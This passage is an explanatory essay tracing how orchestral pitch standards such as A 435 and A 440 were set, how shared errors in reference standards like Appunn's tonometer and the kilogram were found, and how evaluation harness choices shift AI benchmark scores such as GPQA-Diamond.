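The Paris Opera had lowered its pitch in 1824 to help Madame Branchu, a singer whose voice was failing. Then a horn player, Jean Mengal, shortened his horn without asking anyone. His colleagues went back to their old, sharper instruments or cut down their new ones, and by 1829 the orchestra was high again. Nobody retuned the rehearsal pianos, which stayed at 425.5. With the orchestra at 440, singers were learning their parts 58 cents lower than they would have to perform them. (Elsewhere in his history Ellis gives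 the orchestra's pitch that year as 434, which would make the gap 34 cents.)

Conductors could have stopped this, but Ellis thought they preferred to avoid quarrels with their players. Instrument makers had no reason to stop it. Gribenski describes a new taste for "bright sounds", which people associated with higher pitch, and makers could sell higher-pitched instruments to players who wanted to stand out. Ellis, however, thought that sharpened wind instruments lost their roundness and tended to scream.

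Larger halls may also have added to the demand for a brighter sound, which people often say carries better, but none of the cases above depends on the size of a hall. The heat of a full theatre certainly raised the pitch of the wind instruments during a performance, as at Covent Garden.

Maintenance gradually raised the pitch of organs. Cleaning the dust from a pipe sharpens it, as does trimming its end, which builders often did during repairs. Green's untouched organs stand at about 423, but Ellis measured the one Green built for St George's Chapel, Windsor, at 427.8 and attributed the difference to trimming. Some of the old organs in Ellis's tables must therefore have been a little flatter when they were new.

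### Who gained, and who paid?

Higher pitch gave wind players the brilliance they wanted and brought instrument makers orders. Singers suffered most, because a voice can't be retuned. A soprano performing Handel with the Philharmonic in 1874 had to sing every note 127 cents higher than at the pitch of Handel's tuning fork.

To find out how much that mattered, Ellis tested 542 members of London choirs. They sang scales up and down from four different tuning forks, and each singer marked the highest and lowest notes they could sing easily. Among the sopranos, the lowest upper limit was 704 Hz. When A is 422.5 Hz, the F at the top of the treble staff is 671 Hz, so all of them could reach it comfortably. When A is 454.7 Hz, the same written note is 722 Hz, and some of them could not reach it comfortably.

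Star singers could sometimes get the pitch lowered, as Branchu did in Paris and Christine Nilsson and Adelina Patti later did in London, but chorus singers didn't have that influence. Some singers preferred high pitch. The organist at Covent Garden told Ellis that the singers there had objected to the lower pitch and claimed they couldn't sing in tune with it. Ellis thought they had just got used to the high pitch and would soon complain if they had to sing older music at it.

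The higher pitch also made older instruments hard to use with others. At Halifax the organ was so flat that the organist had to transpose by a semitone whenever he played with other instruments at festivals. At a musical festival in Newcastle in 1842, the conductor, George Smart, complained that the organ of St Nicholas's was too low, and several members of the orchestra found it difficult to play with. Yet its pitch, A 428.7, was higher than the Philharmonic's had been in 1813. Piano makers coped by offering a choice of pitches. Broadwood tuned concert pianos to the high pitch, pianos for private instrumental music to a medium pitch of A 446.2, and pianos that accompanied singers at home to a lower one.

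Lowering the pitch again was expensive, because players can slacken strings but orchestras have to replace many wind instruments. The Dresden theatre put the price of a new set of these at about £900, and a similar estimate for Covent Garden was £1,000. Ellis thought this expense was nothing compared with the loss of one great singer's voice.

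## How was a standard pitch agreed, and did it hold?

In 1859 France fixed A at 435 Hz by decree, accepting the cost of new wind instruments. Several countries copied the French pitch, but Britain ended up at 439 and the United States at 440, partly because people there misread or adjusted the French standard. Five European countries accepted 440 at a conference in London in 1939. That is still the international standard, though many orchestras now tune a little above it.

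### The French commission

The physicist Jules-Antoine Lissajous began the campaign for a standard pitch in 1855 with a speech to a Paris society for the encouragement of industry. He pointed out that France had official standards for weights and measures but none for musical pitch. He sounded seven tuning forks to show that A had risen by about a whole tone since the reign of Louis XIV, and warned that the rise was ruining singers' voices. *Écrire l'histoire du la* (Gribenski, 2019) recounts that the leading instrument makers liked the idea for commercial reasons and pressed the government to act.

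Lissajous left the choice of number to others, but he did suggest giving the B above middle C exactly 1,000 vibrations, to tie pitch to the decimal system. The French counted each swing of a prong, in either direction, as one vibration, so this means 500 Hz and puts A at about 445. The Paris Opera was then at 448, so singers would have gained very little. (According to the University of Houston's *A = 440*, Lissajous proposed 435 in 1855, but the passages that Gribenski quotes from the speech don't support this.)

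The minister of state appointed a commission in July 1858. M Shepherd Piano's *Tuning Forks and Pitch* lists twelve members. Six were composers: Auber, Berlioz, Halévy, Meyerbeer, Rossini and Thomas. Lissajous and César Despretz were physicists, and the other four served the state, one as a general. The instrument makers who had lobbied for the commission were not on it.

The commission asked opera houses and conductors across Europe for their tuning forks and measured them with a siren, a device that whistles at a pitch proportional to the speed of its spinning disc. The Spectator published some of the results in March 1859:

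| Place | French vibrations | A (Hz) | Cents above 435 |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Philharmonic | 910 | 455 | 78 |
| St Petersburg | 903 | 451.5 | 64 |
| Prague | 899 | 449.5 | 57 |
| Leipzig | 897 | 448.5 | 53 |
| Paris | 896 | 448 | 51 |
| Munich | 896 | 448 | 51 |
| Dresden | 882 | 441 | 24 |

The commission chose 435. Cavanagh, in *A brief history of the establishment of international standard pitch a=440 hertz*, calls this a compromise between about 450, which was too high for singers, and about 422, which would have disappointed audiences used to a brilliant sound. 435 is almost exactly in the middle, 51 cents below the Paris Opera and 50 cents above Ellis's "mean pitch".

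The opera at Karlsruhe in Germany already used 435. According to Roel Hollander's *Diapason Normal” (A4=435Hz)*, a page by a campaigner for A 432, the conductor there had found that this pitch tired his singers least and suited operas of every period, and the commission took his fork as its model. Gribenski similarly reports that the commission justified its number by the natural range of voices rather than by the decimal system, because it wanted people to be able to go on singing French opera. The number came from musicians, while physicists supplied the measurements and a way to copy the fork.

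Evidence against a steady rise in pitch soon appeared. In December 1859 The Spectator reported that a French musician, de la Fage, had found a tuning fork that had belonged to the composer Grétry. It gave 439, so the Opéra-Comique in Grétry's time had apparently played higher than the new standard of 435. But one fork is weak evidence of what an orchestra played, and 435 would have been easier on singers whether or not earlier orchestras had used it.

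### The decree and the fork

The government issued its decree on 16 February 1859, about two weeks after the commission reported. It worked as follows:

- The standard fork went to the Paris Conservatoire.
- Every musical establishment that the state authorised had to have a copy verified against it.
- The new pitch took effect on 1 July in Paris and on 1 December in the provinces. After those dates, establishments could admit only instruments that someone had verified.
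- Officials were to inspect the forks and instruments regularly.

At the end of May the government assigned Lissajous to check and stamp every new fork. He had hinted in a footnote to his 1855 speech that he had a method ready. He fixed a small mirror to one prong of each of two forks and bounced a beam of light off both onto a screen. The light drew a steady ellipse if the forks had the same pitch, and an ellipse that kept changing shape if they didn't.

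French pitch could therefore be traced in a few steps, from a theatre's stamped fork through Lissajous to the fork at the Conservatoire. The standard was expensive to enforce. Bruyninckx (2023), reviewing Gribenski's book on the subject in *Fanny Gribenski, Tuning the World*, mentions the large-scale replacement of instruments, the organisation of testing, and the need to persuade musicians.

The Conservatoire's fork didn't quite match the decree, which set the pitch at 870 French vibrations, or 435 Hz. Encyclopedia Britannica gives the fork's frequency as 870.9, or 435.45 Hz, at 15 °C. By Koenig's coefficient, the fork would have given exactly 435 Hz at about 24 °C. A perfect copy of the fork was therefore sharper than the law required, by less than 2 cents. No orchestra would notice the difference, but it meant that France had two standards, a *norme* of 435 Hz and an *étalon* of 435.45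 Hz.

### Britain chooses C 528

The Spectator thought that royal commissions and government orders about musical instruments would not work in England. It suggested that a few leading musicians should meet and adopt the French pitch. The Society of Arts, a London body that encouraged the arts and industry, took up the question instead. According to The Spectator, everyone at the Society's first meeting on the question, in June 1859, agreed that a uniform pitch would be a great advantage, and they appointed a committee to choose one.

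McGee Flutes' *Society of Arts Pitch* tries to identify the committee's members, of whom there were about fifty. They included piano makers, organ builders, army bandmasters, the physicist Charles Wheatstone, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, and G. T. Driffield, the clergyman who owned "Handel's" fork when Ellis wrote about it. Unlike the French commission, the committee included the people who would have to make the new instruments, but it could not force anyone to buy them.

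The Society chose C 528. Gribenski (2020), in *Plenty of pitches*, explains that the Society wanted to emphasize science more than the French had, and presented the number as a compromise between mathematics and current practice. C 528 is mathematically convenient because in just intonation, a tuning system that uses simple ratios, a scale starting on the C an octave lower has a whole-number frequency for every white key: 264, 297, 330, 352, 396, 440, 495 and 528. The A in this scale is 440, which Scheibler had recommended in 1834. A congress of physicists at Stuttgart proposed both C 528 and A 440 that year, but The Spectator later noted that nothing practical came of the proposal.

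Defining the standard by C caused trouble, because the A that goes with a given C depends on the tuning system. By Ellis's conversion rules, C 528 goes with:

- A 440 in just intonation;
- A 441.4 in meantone temperament;
- A 444 in equal temperament.

Broadwood had moved its pianos to equal temperament between 1844 and 1846, and organ builders began to follow in the 1850s. A tuner who set a piano's C to 528 and tuned the rest in equal temperament would therefore get an A of 444, 16 cents above Stuttgart's A.

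In *Society of Arts paper on tuning updated*, the flute maker Terry McGee reconstructs what probably happened. The Society used just intonation to convert Stuttgart's A 440 to C 528. Other people used equal temperament to convert it back and got A 444. The maker of the Society's fork seems to have aimed at the pitch corresponding to A 444 and overshot. McGee's website gives the resulting "Society of Arts pitch" as A 448.4, and McGee suspects that Ellis reached that figure through another equal-tempered conversion. If so, the fork's C was about 533 instead of 528.

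McGee presents this as a likely explanation, not something the Society recorded. If it is right, the fork was 33 cents above the pitch the Society intended, and almost exactly at the 448 Hz that the French had just abolished in Paris.

### Vienna, 15 °C and A 439

The French commission had hoped for, in Gribenski's translation, "an A, always the same, resonating on the whole surface of the universe". A conference in Vienna partly achieved this in 1885, when Austria, Hungary, Italy, Russia, Sweden and three German states agreed to use the French pitch.

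In 1881, on the advice of the composer Giuseppe Verdi, the Italian musicians' association had adopted a rival standard, A 432. This pitch fits with a C of 256, a power of two, because going up three perfect fifths from that C and down an octave gives 432. Its supporters also argued that a low pitch was easier on voices. According to Gribenski, 435 won at Vienna because of its commercial strength, since several admired instrument makers already used it.

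The Vienna conference also discussed temperature. The 15 °C in the description of the French fork was meant for checking the fork, not as the temperature of a concert hall. According to Encyclopedia Britannica, the French government had not considered how heat would affect orchestras when it issued the decree. (The Spectator's translation of the decree doesn't mention a temperature at all.) A proposal at Vienna to use 20 °C instead failed. The change would hardly have affected forks, but it would have mattered for wind instruments, which rise by about 4 Hz between the two temperatures. If instrument makers had aimed for 435 Hz at 20 °C, their flutes and oboes would have been close to the standard in a warm theatre, where most people heard them.

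The London Philharmonic Society lowered its pitch in 1896, but to 439 instead of 435. Its adviser took 59 °F (15 °C) as the temperature at which instruments should give 435, and 68 °F (20 °C) as the normal temperature of a concert room. The adviser then applied the wind-instrument rule of about 1 part in 1,000 per °F:

435 + 435 × (68 − 59) / 1,000 = 438.9

Cavanagh calls this a contrived way of getting round 435, based on a common but mistaken belief in Britain that the French had set the pitch of an instrument in a room at 59 °F, when they had set a frequency. Llewelyn Lloyd, who spoke on the subject at the Royal Society of Arts in 1949, also treated it as a misunderstanding and suggested how it might have started. Cox's 1947 magazine article *Concert Pitch* describes 439 more favourably, as roughly the French pitch corrected to a more practical temperature.

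The calculation was wrong about French law, under which theatres were supposed to play at 435 whatever the weather, but it predicted quite well what orchestras would do. Cox reports that by the end of the century orchestras on the Continent, where 435 was official, were playing at about 439 or 440. Encyclopedia Britannica's contributor measured orchestras in 1899 and concluded that expecting anything more exact than "between 435 and 440" was unrealistic.

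The correction must be applied only once, however. If a maker reads "A 439" without the reference temperature of 68 °F and builds a flute to sound at 439 at 59 °F, then by the same rule the flute will sound at 443 in the concert room.

In 1899 Broadwood persuaded its British competitors to accept 439 Hz for pianos. The owners of the Queen's Hall in London paid to lower the pitch of a large concert organ that had just been installed. Regulations kept British military bands at the old Philharmonic pitch of about 452 Hz until 1927, when, according to McGee Flutes, an amendment to the King's Regulations moved them to 439 Hz.

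### How America got to 440

The United States at first followed the French too. Its piano makers adopted 435 Hz in 1891, and the American Federation of Musicians, the main union for players, did so in 1902. In 1917 the union switched to 440 Hz after a campaign by John Calhoun Deagan, a percussion instrument maker.

Deagan claimed that he was only bringing the French standard up to date. He argued that instruments tuned to 435 were really playing at 440 in the heat of an American vaudeville theatre. Gribenski calls the argument specious, because heat affects instruments in different ways and no single correction covers them all. A metal bell or bar, for example, goes slightly flat in a warm theatre, as a tuning fork does. Gribenski thinks Deagan's motive was probably commercial, since a different American pitch would make it harder for European percussion makers to sell in the United States.

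British and American musicians each applied a temperature correction to the same French decree and got pitches only 4 cents apart. In 1925 the rest of the American music industry adopted 440 Hz.

M Shepherd Piano describes a Deagan tuning fork from about 1920 marked "Official Pitch" and C 523.3, the C that corresponds to A 440 in equal temperament. The Society of Arts had started from the same A but arrived at a C almost 5 Hz higher.

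In 1935 the US Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, endorsed 440 Hz and began to broadcast a tone at that pitch by radio across the country. This worked much better than sending out steel forks, because a piano tuner with a radio could check a fork directly against the laboratory's signal, instead of a copy of a copy, whenever the fork seemed doubtful.

### The 1939 conference

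Radio also gave Europeans a reason to agree on a standard, because listeners could now hear orchestras from several cities in one evening, each at its own pitch. In the 1930s broadcasters pushed for a common one. Bruyninckx describes how acousticians, sound engineers and standards bodies worked together on it and presented a shared pitch as a sign of international peace.

British representatives held a preliminary meeting in 1938. According to Red Bull Music Academy's *Why Is A440 A Universal Tuning Standard?* (2017), the engineer James Swinburne objected to Britain's pitch of 439 Hz because 439 is a prime number.

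On 11 May 1939, at the BBC in London, delegates from Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands agreed on 440. They worked from measurements of recorded orchestras, so they had evidence of what people actually played, and didn't have to rely on the forks that orchestras claimed to use. But the delegates' countries still had no uniform way of measuring sound. One of the British delegates was Evelyn Broadwood, whose family's firm had sent three forks to the French commission eighty years earlier. (Some reference works date the conference to 1938. Cavanagh traces this to a mistake in a music dictionary.)

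Wind-instrument makers had good reason to welcome the agreement. Cox reports that in Britain alone they had had to make and stock every instrument in two pitches for almost forty years.

The war delayed any practical use of the new standard. In 1947 the BBC began to play a 440 Hz tuning note on its Third Programme, because it feared that the standard would otherwise fall into disuse. The note came from a quartz crystal that vibrated a million times a second. Cavanagh, following Lloyd, gives the steps:

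1. Electronic circuits divided 1,000,000 Hz by 1,000, which gave 1,000 Hz.
2. They multiplied this by 11, which gave 11,000 Hz.
3. They divided this by 25, which gave 440 Hz.

The BBC could not have produced 439 Hz this way. Because 439 is prime, the multiplication could not be split into smaller steps, and the equipment would have had to multiply by 439 all at once. A crystal cut to vibrate at a multiple of 439 Hz would have avoided this, but the BBC's vibrated at 1,000,000 Hz.

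Cavanagh could not tell from Lloyd's account whether this decided the choice of 440. Swinburne's objection shows that at least one person in the British discussions cared about the factors of 439 before the conference, but the Americans had been using 440 since 1917 for other reasons. British makers also had little reason to resist a change of 4 cents. The French had to accept a larger change, since 440 is 20 cents above 435.

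The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted A 440 in 1955 and reaffirmed it in 1975, in the standard now called ISO 16. (Gribenski's 2019 article gives the first date as 1953, but her 2020 article and Cavanagh both have 1955.)

Cavanagh presumes that the delegates meant 440 as a compromise between the low pitches of the 18th century and the brilliant ones of the 19th. Gribenski, who has worked in the archives of the conference and its participants, puts more weight on commerce and national power. The publisher's summary of *Tuning the World* (Gribenski, 2023) attributes the outcome to the influence of a few powerful nations. The sequence of events supports this. French opera composers picked 435 to suit singers, instrument makers' sales helped it beat 432 at Vienna, and the American music industry then replaced it with 440. People used physics at every stage to measure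 and copy forks and to generate tones, but it gave them no reason to prefer one of these numbers for music. Even the mathematical arguments led to different pitches, including B 500, C 528 and A 432.

### What players did afterwards

The musicologist Arthur Mendel tuned an electronic organ for use with New York orchestras in the late 1940s and early 1950s. By then 440 had been the American standard for over twenty years. Mendel found it hard to get the players to tune to it, and when the organ was at 440, it sounded flat against the orchestra during the performance. It no longer sounded flat when he tuned it to 444. Mendel concluded that New York players usually played at 444 and drifted back to it even after tuning to 440.

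Habit may not be the only cause. By the wind-instrument rule, 9 °F of warming would also raise an orchestra from 440 to 444, but it would not raise the pitch of an electronic organ. Cavanagh suggests another possibility, that some musicians remember the exact pitch of the piano they grew up with and find it hard to depart from that pitch. Mendel did not report the temperature, so we can't separate these causes from his account.

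By 2011, the New York Philharmonic favoured 442 and the London Philharmonic 440 (Day, 2011, *Pitch standards, playback speeds, and metronome marks*), a difference of 8 cents. Gribenski gives the present range for orchestras as 440 to 444, or 16 cents, compared with 54 cents for the orchestras in The Spectator's 1859 list. Compliance with ISO 16 is therefore loose, but pitches are much closer together than they were before anyone tried to standardise them. Gribenski adds that today's differences come from deliberate choices, while the older ones usually came from local circumstances. Some orchestras go above 440 because they want a brighter sound, a taste that also helped push pitch up in the 19th century.

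Dickey's *Pitch Battles* reports that in 1988 more than a dozen opera stars, including Plácido Domingo, Luciano Pavarotti and Birgit Nilsson, signed a petition asking the Italian government to lower the standard pitch. They had much the same interest as the singers of the 1850s. At about the same time, the American political activist Lyndon LaRouche was campaigning for a return to Verdi's 432.

The Vrijzinnige Partij, a small Dutch party that campaigns for 432 Hz, has argued that 440 Hz causes disarray in society and that the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels was responsible for the 440 Hz standard. Germany did sign the 1939 agreement, but American musicians had adopted 440 Hz in 1917, sixteen years before the Nazis came to power.

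## How is an error in a reference standard found?

To find an error in a reference standard, someone has to check the standard against something that doesn't share the error. Repeating the measurement carefully is not enough. In 1860 J. H. Griesbach measured tuning forks by matching each one to a quarter of a thick string and recording the slower vibrations of the whole string on a moving strip of paper. Ellis admired Griesbach's "extreme care", but later measurements put three of the forks 11 to 27 cents above Griesbach's figures. A fork that Griesbach had measured at 528 Hz, the pitch the Society of Arts chose for its C, was actually at 534.46 Hz.

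### Counting beats

When two notes of nearly the same pitch sound together, the sound swells and fades regularly. These pulses are called beats, and their number per second equals the difference between the two frequencies. Tuning forks at 440 Hz and 436 Hz beat four times a second. Ellis found beats easiest to count at two to five a second. Faster beats run together, and in slower ones each swell lasts too long to time well.

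Beats show how far apart two forks are in pitch, but not which one is sharper. In an earlier paper on the sensitivity of the ear, Ellis recommended warming one of the forks under an arm for a minute, which flattens it slightly. If the beats then slow down, the warmed fork was the sharper one, and if they speed up, it was the flatter.

Someone who knows that two forks are 4 Hz apart still doesn't know the frequency of either. Scheibler, the silk manufacturer, solved this problem with a set of 52 forks that spanned an octave, which he called a tonometer. The top fork vibrates twice as fast as the bottom one, so the difference between them is equal to the frequency of the bottom fork. If that frequency is f, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the beats per second between neighbouring forks, then

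b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = 2f − f = f

The method needs a clock but no separate standard of pitch. If the top fork isn't exactly an octave above the bottom one, it will beat with the bottom fork's true octave. When the top fork is sharp by c beats a second, f is the sum minus c, and when it is flat by c, f is the sum plus c.

Ellis could not find Scheibler's 52 forks, but he borrowed another set of 56 that had belonged to Scheibler. They were supposed to run from 220 to 440 Hz in 55 steps of four beats a second. Ellis timed each adjacent pair repeatedly for 40 seconds with a ship's chronometer and found exactly four beats a second in only 32 of the steps. The others ranged from about 3.8 to 4.2. Corrected to 59 °F, the 55 steps added up to 219.77 beats a second. Because the top fork was an octave above the bottom one, this sum was also the bottom fork's frequency in Hz, and the top fork was 439.54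 Hz.

The weakness of the method is that small errors add up if they all go the same way. A set starting at 256 Hz has 64 steps of four beats a second, and an error of only 0.01 beats a second in the same direction in every step would put the answer out by 0.64 Hz. Random counting mistakes mostly cancel, because some counts are too high and others too low.

### The Appunn tonometer

A set of forks is hard to check by comparing notes a fifth apart, because the beats die away too soon to count. Georg Appunn, an instrument maker in Hanau, Germany, replaced the forks with harmonium reeds. One of his tonometers had 65 reeds, nominally from 256 to 512 Hz in steps of four beats a second. Reeds have strong overtones, so a slightly mistuned interval produces obvious beats. Sound & Science's *Appunn's 'tenor' Tonometer* describes this as a great advantage. To measure a fork, the user found the reeds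 just above and below it in pitch and counted its beats with each.

Ellis worked with this instrument for a long time without finding an error, and used it for his first paper on musical pitch in 1877. It gave 258.4 Hz for a Koenig fork marked 256 Hz, and Ellis blamed Koenig for the difference. William Preyer, a professor at Jena, got 258.2 Hz with the same type of instrument. Koenig quotes Preyer as calling even the first decimal completely reliable.

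Other methods gave results much closer to Koenig's. Alfred Mayer, in New Jersey, attached a metal point to a fork so that it drew a wave on smoked paper, while an electric spark marked the paper every two seconds. Counting the waves between the marks gave 255.96 Hz. Herbert McLeod and George Clarke got about 256.28 Hz with an optical method.

Ellis had good reasons to trust the tonometer, but his checks could not have revealed this error. He counted beats for 20 seconds at a time and reasoned that miscounting by one would cause an error of only a twentieth of a vibration per second. The true error at each step was smaller, about 0.03 beats per second, or less than one extra beat in 20 seconds. But it had the same sign in all 64 steps, so the errors added up to almost 2 Hz. Checking the musical intervals would not have helped either, because raising every frequency by the same proportion leaves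 the ratios between them unchanged.

In *Absolute Pitch* (1877), the English physicist Lord Rayleigh argued that the discrepancy was too large to be an accident and was probably caused by the reeds affecting each other. Appunn had mounted them on one board, in one box of air.

Ellis got permission to take two of the tonometers from the South Kensington Museum to King's College London, which had copies. He was shocked to find that the copies weren't quite in tune with each other. He then compared the beats within a box with the beats between boxes:

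1. He chose three neighbouring reeds in one box, L, M and N, counted the beats of L with M and of M with N, and added them.
2. In the other box he found Q, a reed with about the same pitch as M. He counted the beats of L with Q and of Q with N, and added those.

Both sums should equal the difference between L and N. Q needn't match M exactly. If it is slightly sharp, it adds as much to one count as it takes from the other. Yet the sum from within a single box was always larger. At first the excess seemed to be about 1%. Ellis kept counting for many weeks, sometimes with the reeds at opposite ends of the museum, at least 50 feet apart, and himself midway between them. The average excess was 76 parts in 10,000. For reeds L and N that were nominally 8 Hz apart, this means 8 beats a second within the box and about 7.94 between boxes.

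Both instruments had the same fault, so measuring Koenig's fork with either would probably have given about 258 Hz. Ellis found the fault by taking a measurement with the neighbouring reeds no longer in the same box.

In autumn 1879 he confirmed the result by measuring the reeds of all three South Kensington tonometers against Scheibler's forks. The reeds marked 256 to 512 actually ran from about 254 to 508 Hz. The lowest octave of a 57-reed model needed the same correction. A 33-reed model needed a correction of 83 parts in 10,000, but most of its reeds were slightly flatter than the larger instrument's, and its octave wasn't quite perfect.

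Ellis didn't know why the beats were too fast. Koenig compared the reeds to pendulums that disturb one another's swing. One of Koenig's experiments, with a fork and a resonating tube, shows a similar effect. A 256 Hz fork went sharp by about 0.035 Hz when he tuned the tube to 248 Hz, and flat by the same amount when he tuned it to 264 Hz. Two reeds that pushed each other's pitch apart in this way would beat too fast, though Koenig did not test this on reeds.

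### Was Koenig's fork right?

In McLeod's optical method, an observer looks at white lines on a turning cylinder through the shadow of a vibrating fork. The observer sees a dark wave, which stands still when the number of lines passing each second equals the fork's frequency. The method uses no beats or reeds. Ellis used Scheibler's forks to measure nine forks that McLeod had also measured. Their results differed by at most 0.08 Hz, and by 0.02 Hz or less for six of the forks. For Koenig's 256 fork, McLeod got 256.30 Hz and Ellis got 256.31 Hz. Ellis apologised to Koenig in print, explaining that the unknown error in Appunn's instrument had misled him.

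That left an excess of 0.3 Hz, which temperature explains. Both figures are for 15 °C, but Koenig's old standard fork gave exactly 256 Hz only at 26.2 °C. By Koenig's coefficient, cooling it by 11.2 °C would raise it by 11.2 × 0.0286, or 0.32 Hz, to 256.32. Koenig had meant the fork to be right at 20 °C, so part of the excess was his own small tuning error. The 2.4 Hz excess that Ellis originally reported therefore breaks down roughly like this:

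| Cause | Hz |
|---|---|
| Interaction between Appunn's reeds | 2.0 |
| Koenig's fork was slightly sharp at 20 °C | 0.18 |
| The fork was at 15 °C instead of 20 °C | 0.14 |
| Unexplained | 0.1 |

The last three figures are less certain than the first because they depend on the assumptions that Ellis's 1877 reading was for 15 °C and that his fork matched Koenig's own.

Koenig also used an independent check to find the 0.45 Hz error in France's official fork. He started with a new 256 Hz fork, which he had tuned with his fork-driven clock at 20 °C. He tuned a second fork 5 Hz higher, to 261 Hz, by counting beats. He then tuned a third to vibrate exactly five times for every three vibrations of the second, which gives 435 Hz. He made a copy of the third fork 0.24 Hz flatter, so that it would vibrate at 435 Hz at 15 °C. He left the copy beside the official fork at the Conservatoire for several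 days so that both would reach the same temperature, and then counted the beats between them.

Koenig warned that this result was less exact than his others. The official fork stood on a resonance box, which made its sound die away so fast that he could count beats for only about 20 seconds. He could not find the source of the error, because nobody had published the experiments behind the official value.

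### Laboratories that are precise but disagree

ISO (1998) defines trueness as how close the average of many results is to the true or accepted value, and precision as how close the results are to each other. Appunn's tonometer had good precision but poor trueness.

To estimate precision, several laboratories can test the same samples, each the same number of times. This is the basic method in ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), whose part on repeatability and reproducibility reached its third edition in December 2025. The usual formula is

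s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

- s_r² is the repeatability variance, which measures how much results vary within a laboratory.
- s_L² is the between-laboratory variance, which measures how much the laboratories' underlying averages differ.
- s_R² is the reproducibility variance, which describes results from different laboratories.

A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so taking the square root gives a figure in the original units.

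Suppose three laboratories each run the same benchmark on the same AI model three times:

| Laboratory | Scores (%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 71, 72 | 71 | 1 |
| B | 75, 76, 77 | 76 | 1 |
| C | 80, 81, 82 | 81 | 1 |

The repeatability variance is 1. The variance of the three averages is 25, but some of this comes from ordinary variation between runs. An average of three runs has a variance of 1/3 from this cause alone, so

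s_L² = 25 − 0.33 = 24.67

s_R² = 24.67 + 1 = 25.67

The square root of 25.67 is about 5.1 points. Each laboratory could truthfully report a standard deviation of 1 point, but the figure that matters for comparing scores between laboratories is five times as large. If each ran the test 100 times, the random error in its average would fall to 0.1 points, and the 5-point gaps would remain. (Three laboratories are too few for a reliable estimate of s_L, so a real study would need more.)

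This calculation finds differences between laboratories, but it misses any error they all share. If Ellis and Preyer had been the only participants, their results of 258.4 and 258.2 would have suggested excellent reproducibility. Similarly, no matter how many laboratories had run the original CORE-Bench, its grader would have rejected "96.12" in all of them.

### The kilogram

From 1889 until 20 May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a single metal cylinder. The cylinder is about 39 mm in both height and diameter and is made of 90% platinum and 10% iridium, according to *International Prototype of the Kilogram (IPK)* from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). BIPM keeps it with six official copies.

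The prototype kilogram was exactly 1 kg by definition, whatever happened to it, and BIPM rarely took it out of storage. Comparisons over about a century showed that most of the official copies had gained mass relative to the prototype. *Kilogram*, from NIST, the US government's measurement laboratory, gives the average gain as around 50 micrograms (µg) in 100 years, or about 1 part in 20 million. A balance measures only the difference between two masses, so the copies might have gained mass, the prototype might have lost some, or both. NIST thinks both is most likely. Having many copies didn't settle the matter, because they were made of the same alloy and BIPM cleaned them in the same way, so they could all have changed together.

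A further comparison in 2014 did not confirm the trend. The official copies had changed by an average of only 1 µg relative to the prototype since the early 1990s. But BIPM found a larger error in the working standards it used to calibrate other countries' kilograms. These had lost mass, so the values based on them were 35 µg too high, although BIPM had estimated the uncertainty at only 7 µg the year before. For more than twenty years it had checked the working standards against each other but not against the prototype, so it had missed the loss they shared.

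In 2019 a constant of nature replaced the cylinder as the standard for the kilogram. The new definition fixes the Planck constant, a basic quantity in quantum physics, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ kg m²/s. The metre and the second have their own definitions, so fixing this number determines the kilogram.

Laboratories can put the definition of the kilogram into practice in very different ways. A Kibble balance compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force that scientists can relate to the Planck constant. In another method, scientists work out how many atoms a nearly perfect silicon sphere contains and add up their masses, which they also get from the Planck constant.

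Now that the kilogram is defined by the Planck constant, scientists can detect any later change in the prototype's mass that is large enough to measure. The new definition doesn't settle whether the prototype lost mass in the century before, because scientists chose the constant's value to match the kilogram as it then was, so that the unit would not suddenly change.

A constant can't get dirty or wear out, but the experiments that use it can still disagree, so laboratories currently use an agreed "consensus value" instead of each relying on its own kilogram. According to BIPM, they will do so until the spread between their results is compatible with the uncertainties they report. In the third comparison, described by Stock, Okubo and colleagues (2026), six institutes used Kibble balances, one used a similar device called a joule balance, and three used silicon spheres. BIPM's *Third Consensus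 Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2026) gives the result. Since 1 March 2026, an object certified as exactly 1 kg under the old definition has had an official mass 12 µg less than 1 kg. The standard uncertainty is 20 µg, so this difference is not good evidence that the prototype itself has changed.

BIPM's *CCM detailed note on the dissemination process after the redefinition* sets the conditions laboratories must meet before they can stop using the consensus value. The experiments that count must give consistent results in two consecutive comparisons, and at least three of them need uncertainties of 20 µg or less for a 1 kg mass. The experiments must also include two independent methods, so laboratories that all used Kibble balances would not qualify, however closely their results agreed.

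## How much does the test software change a question-and-answer score?

On a multiple-choice test, changing the prompt or temperature setting usually moves a recent reasoning model's score by a few points, often no more than repeating the same test would. Changing how the harness extracts answers can move the score by tens of points, because most harnesses mark an answer wrong if they can't extract it. This error, like the fault in Appunn's tonometer, is much the same on every run, so repeating the test won't reveal it.

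### Four harnesses for one science test

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The questions and the answer key are fixed, but anyone who builds a harness for them still has to choose:

- the wording of the prompt, including the form the answer should take;
- whether to put worked examples (other questions with their answers) before the real question;
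- whether to add a system message, a general instruction that comes before the question;
- the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token (a word or part of a word) from those the model rates as likely, with zero meaning that it always takes the likeliest;
- how long the reply can be;
- whether to score the model's written answer or to compare the probabilities it assigns to the options.

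Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared the prompts and settings of four public harnesses:

| Harness | Instruction to the model | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step, then end with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
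| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | End with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

None of these prompts includes worked examples, although older tests often put five before each question.

Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI that shares its name with one of the harnesses. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI found that these differences were not statistically significant and that scores varied about as much when the implementation stayed the same.

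### Can chance explain six points?

If a model has a probability p of getting each question right, and the test has n questions, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

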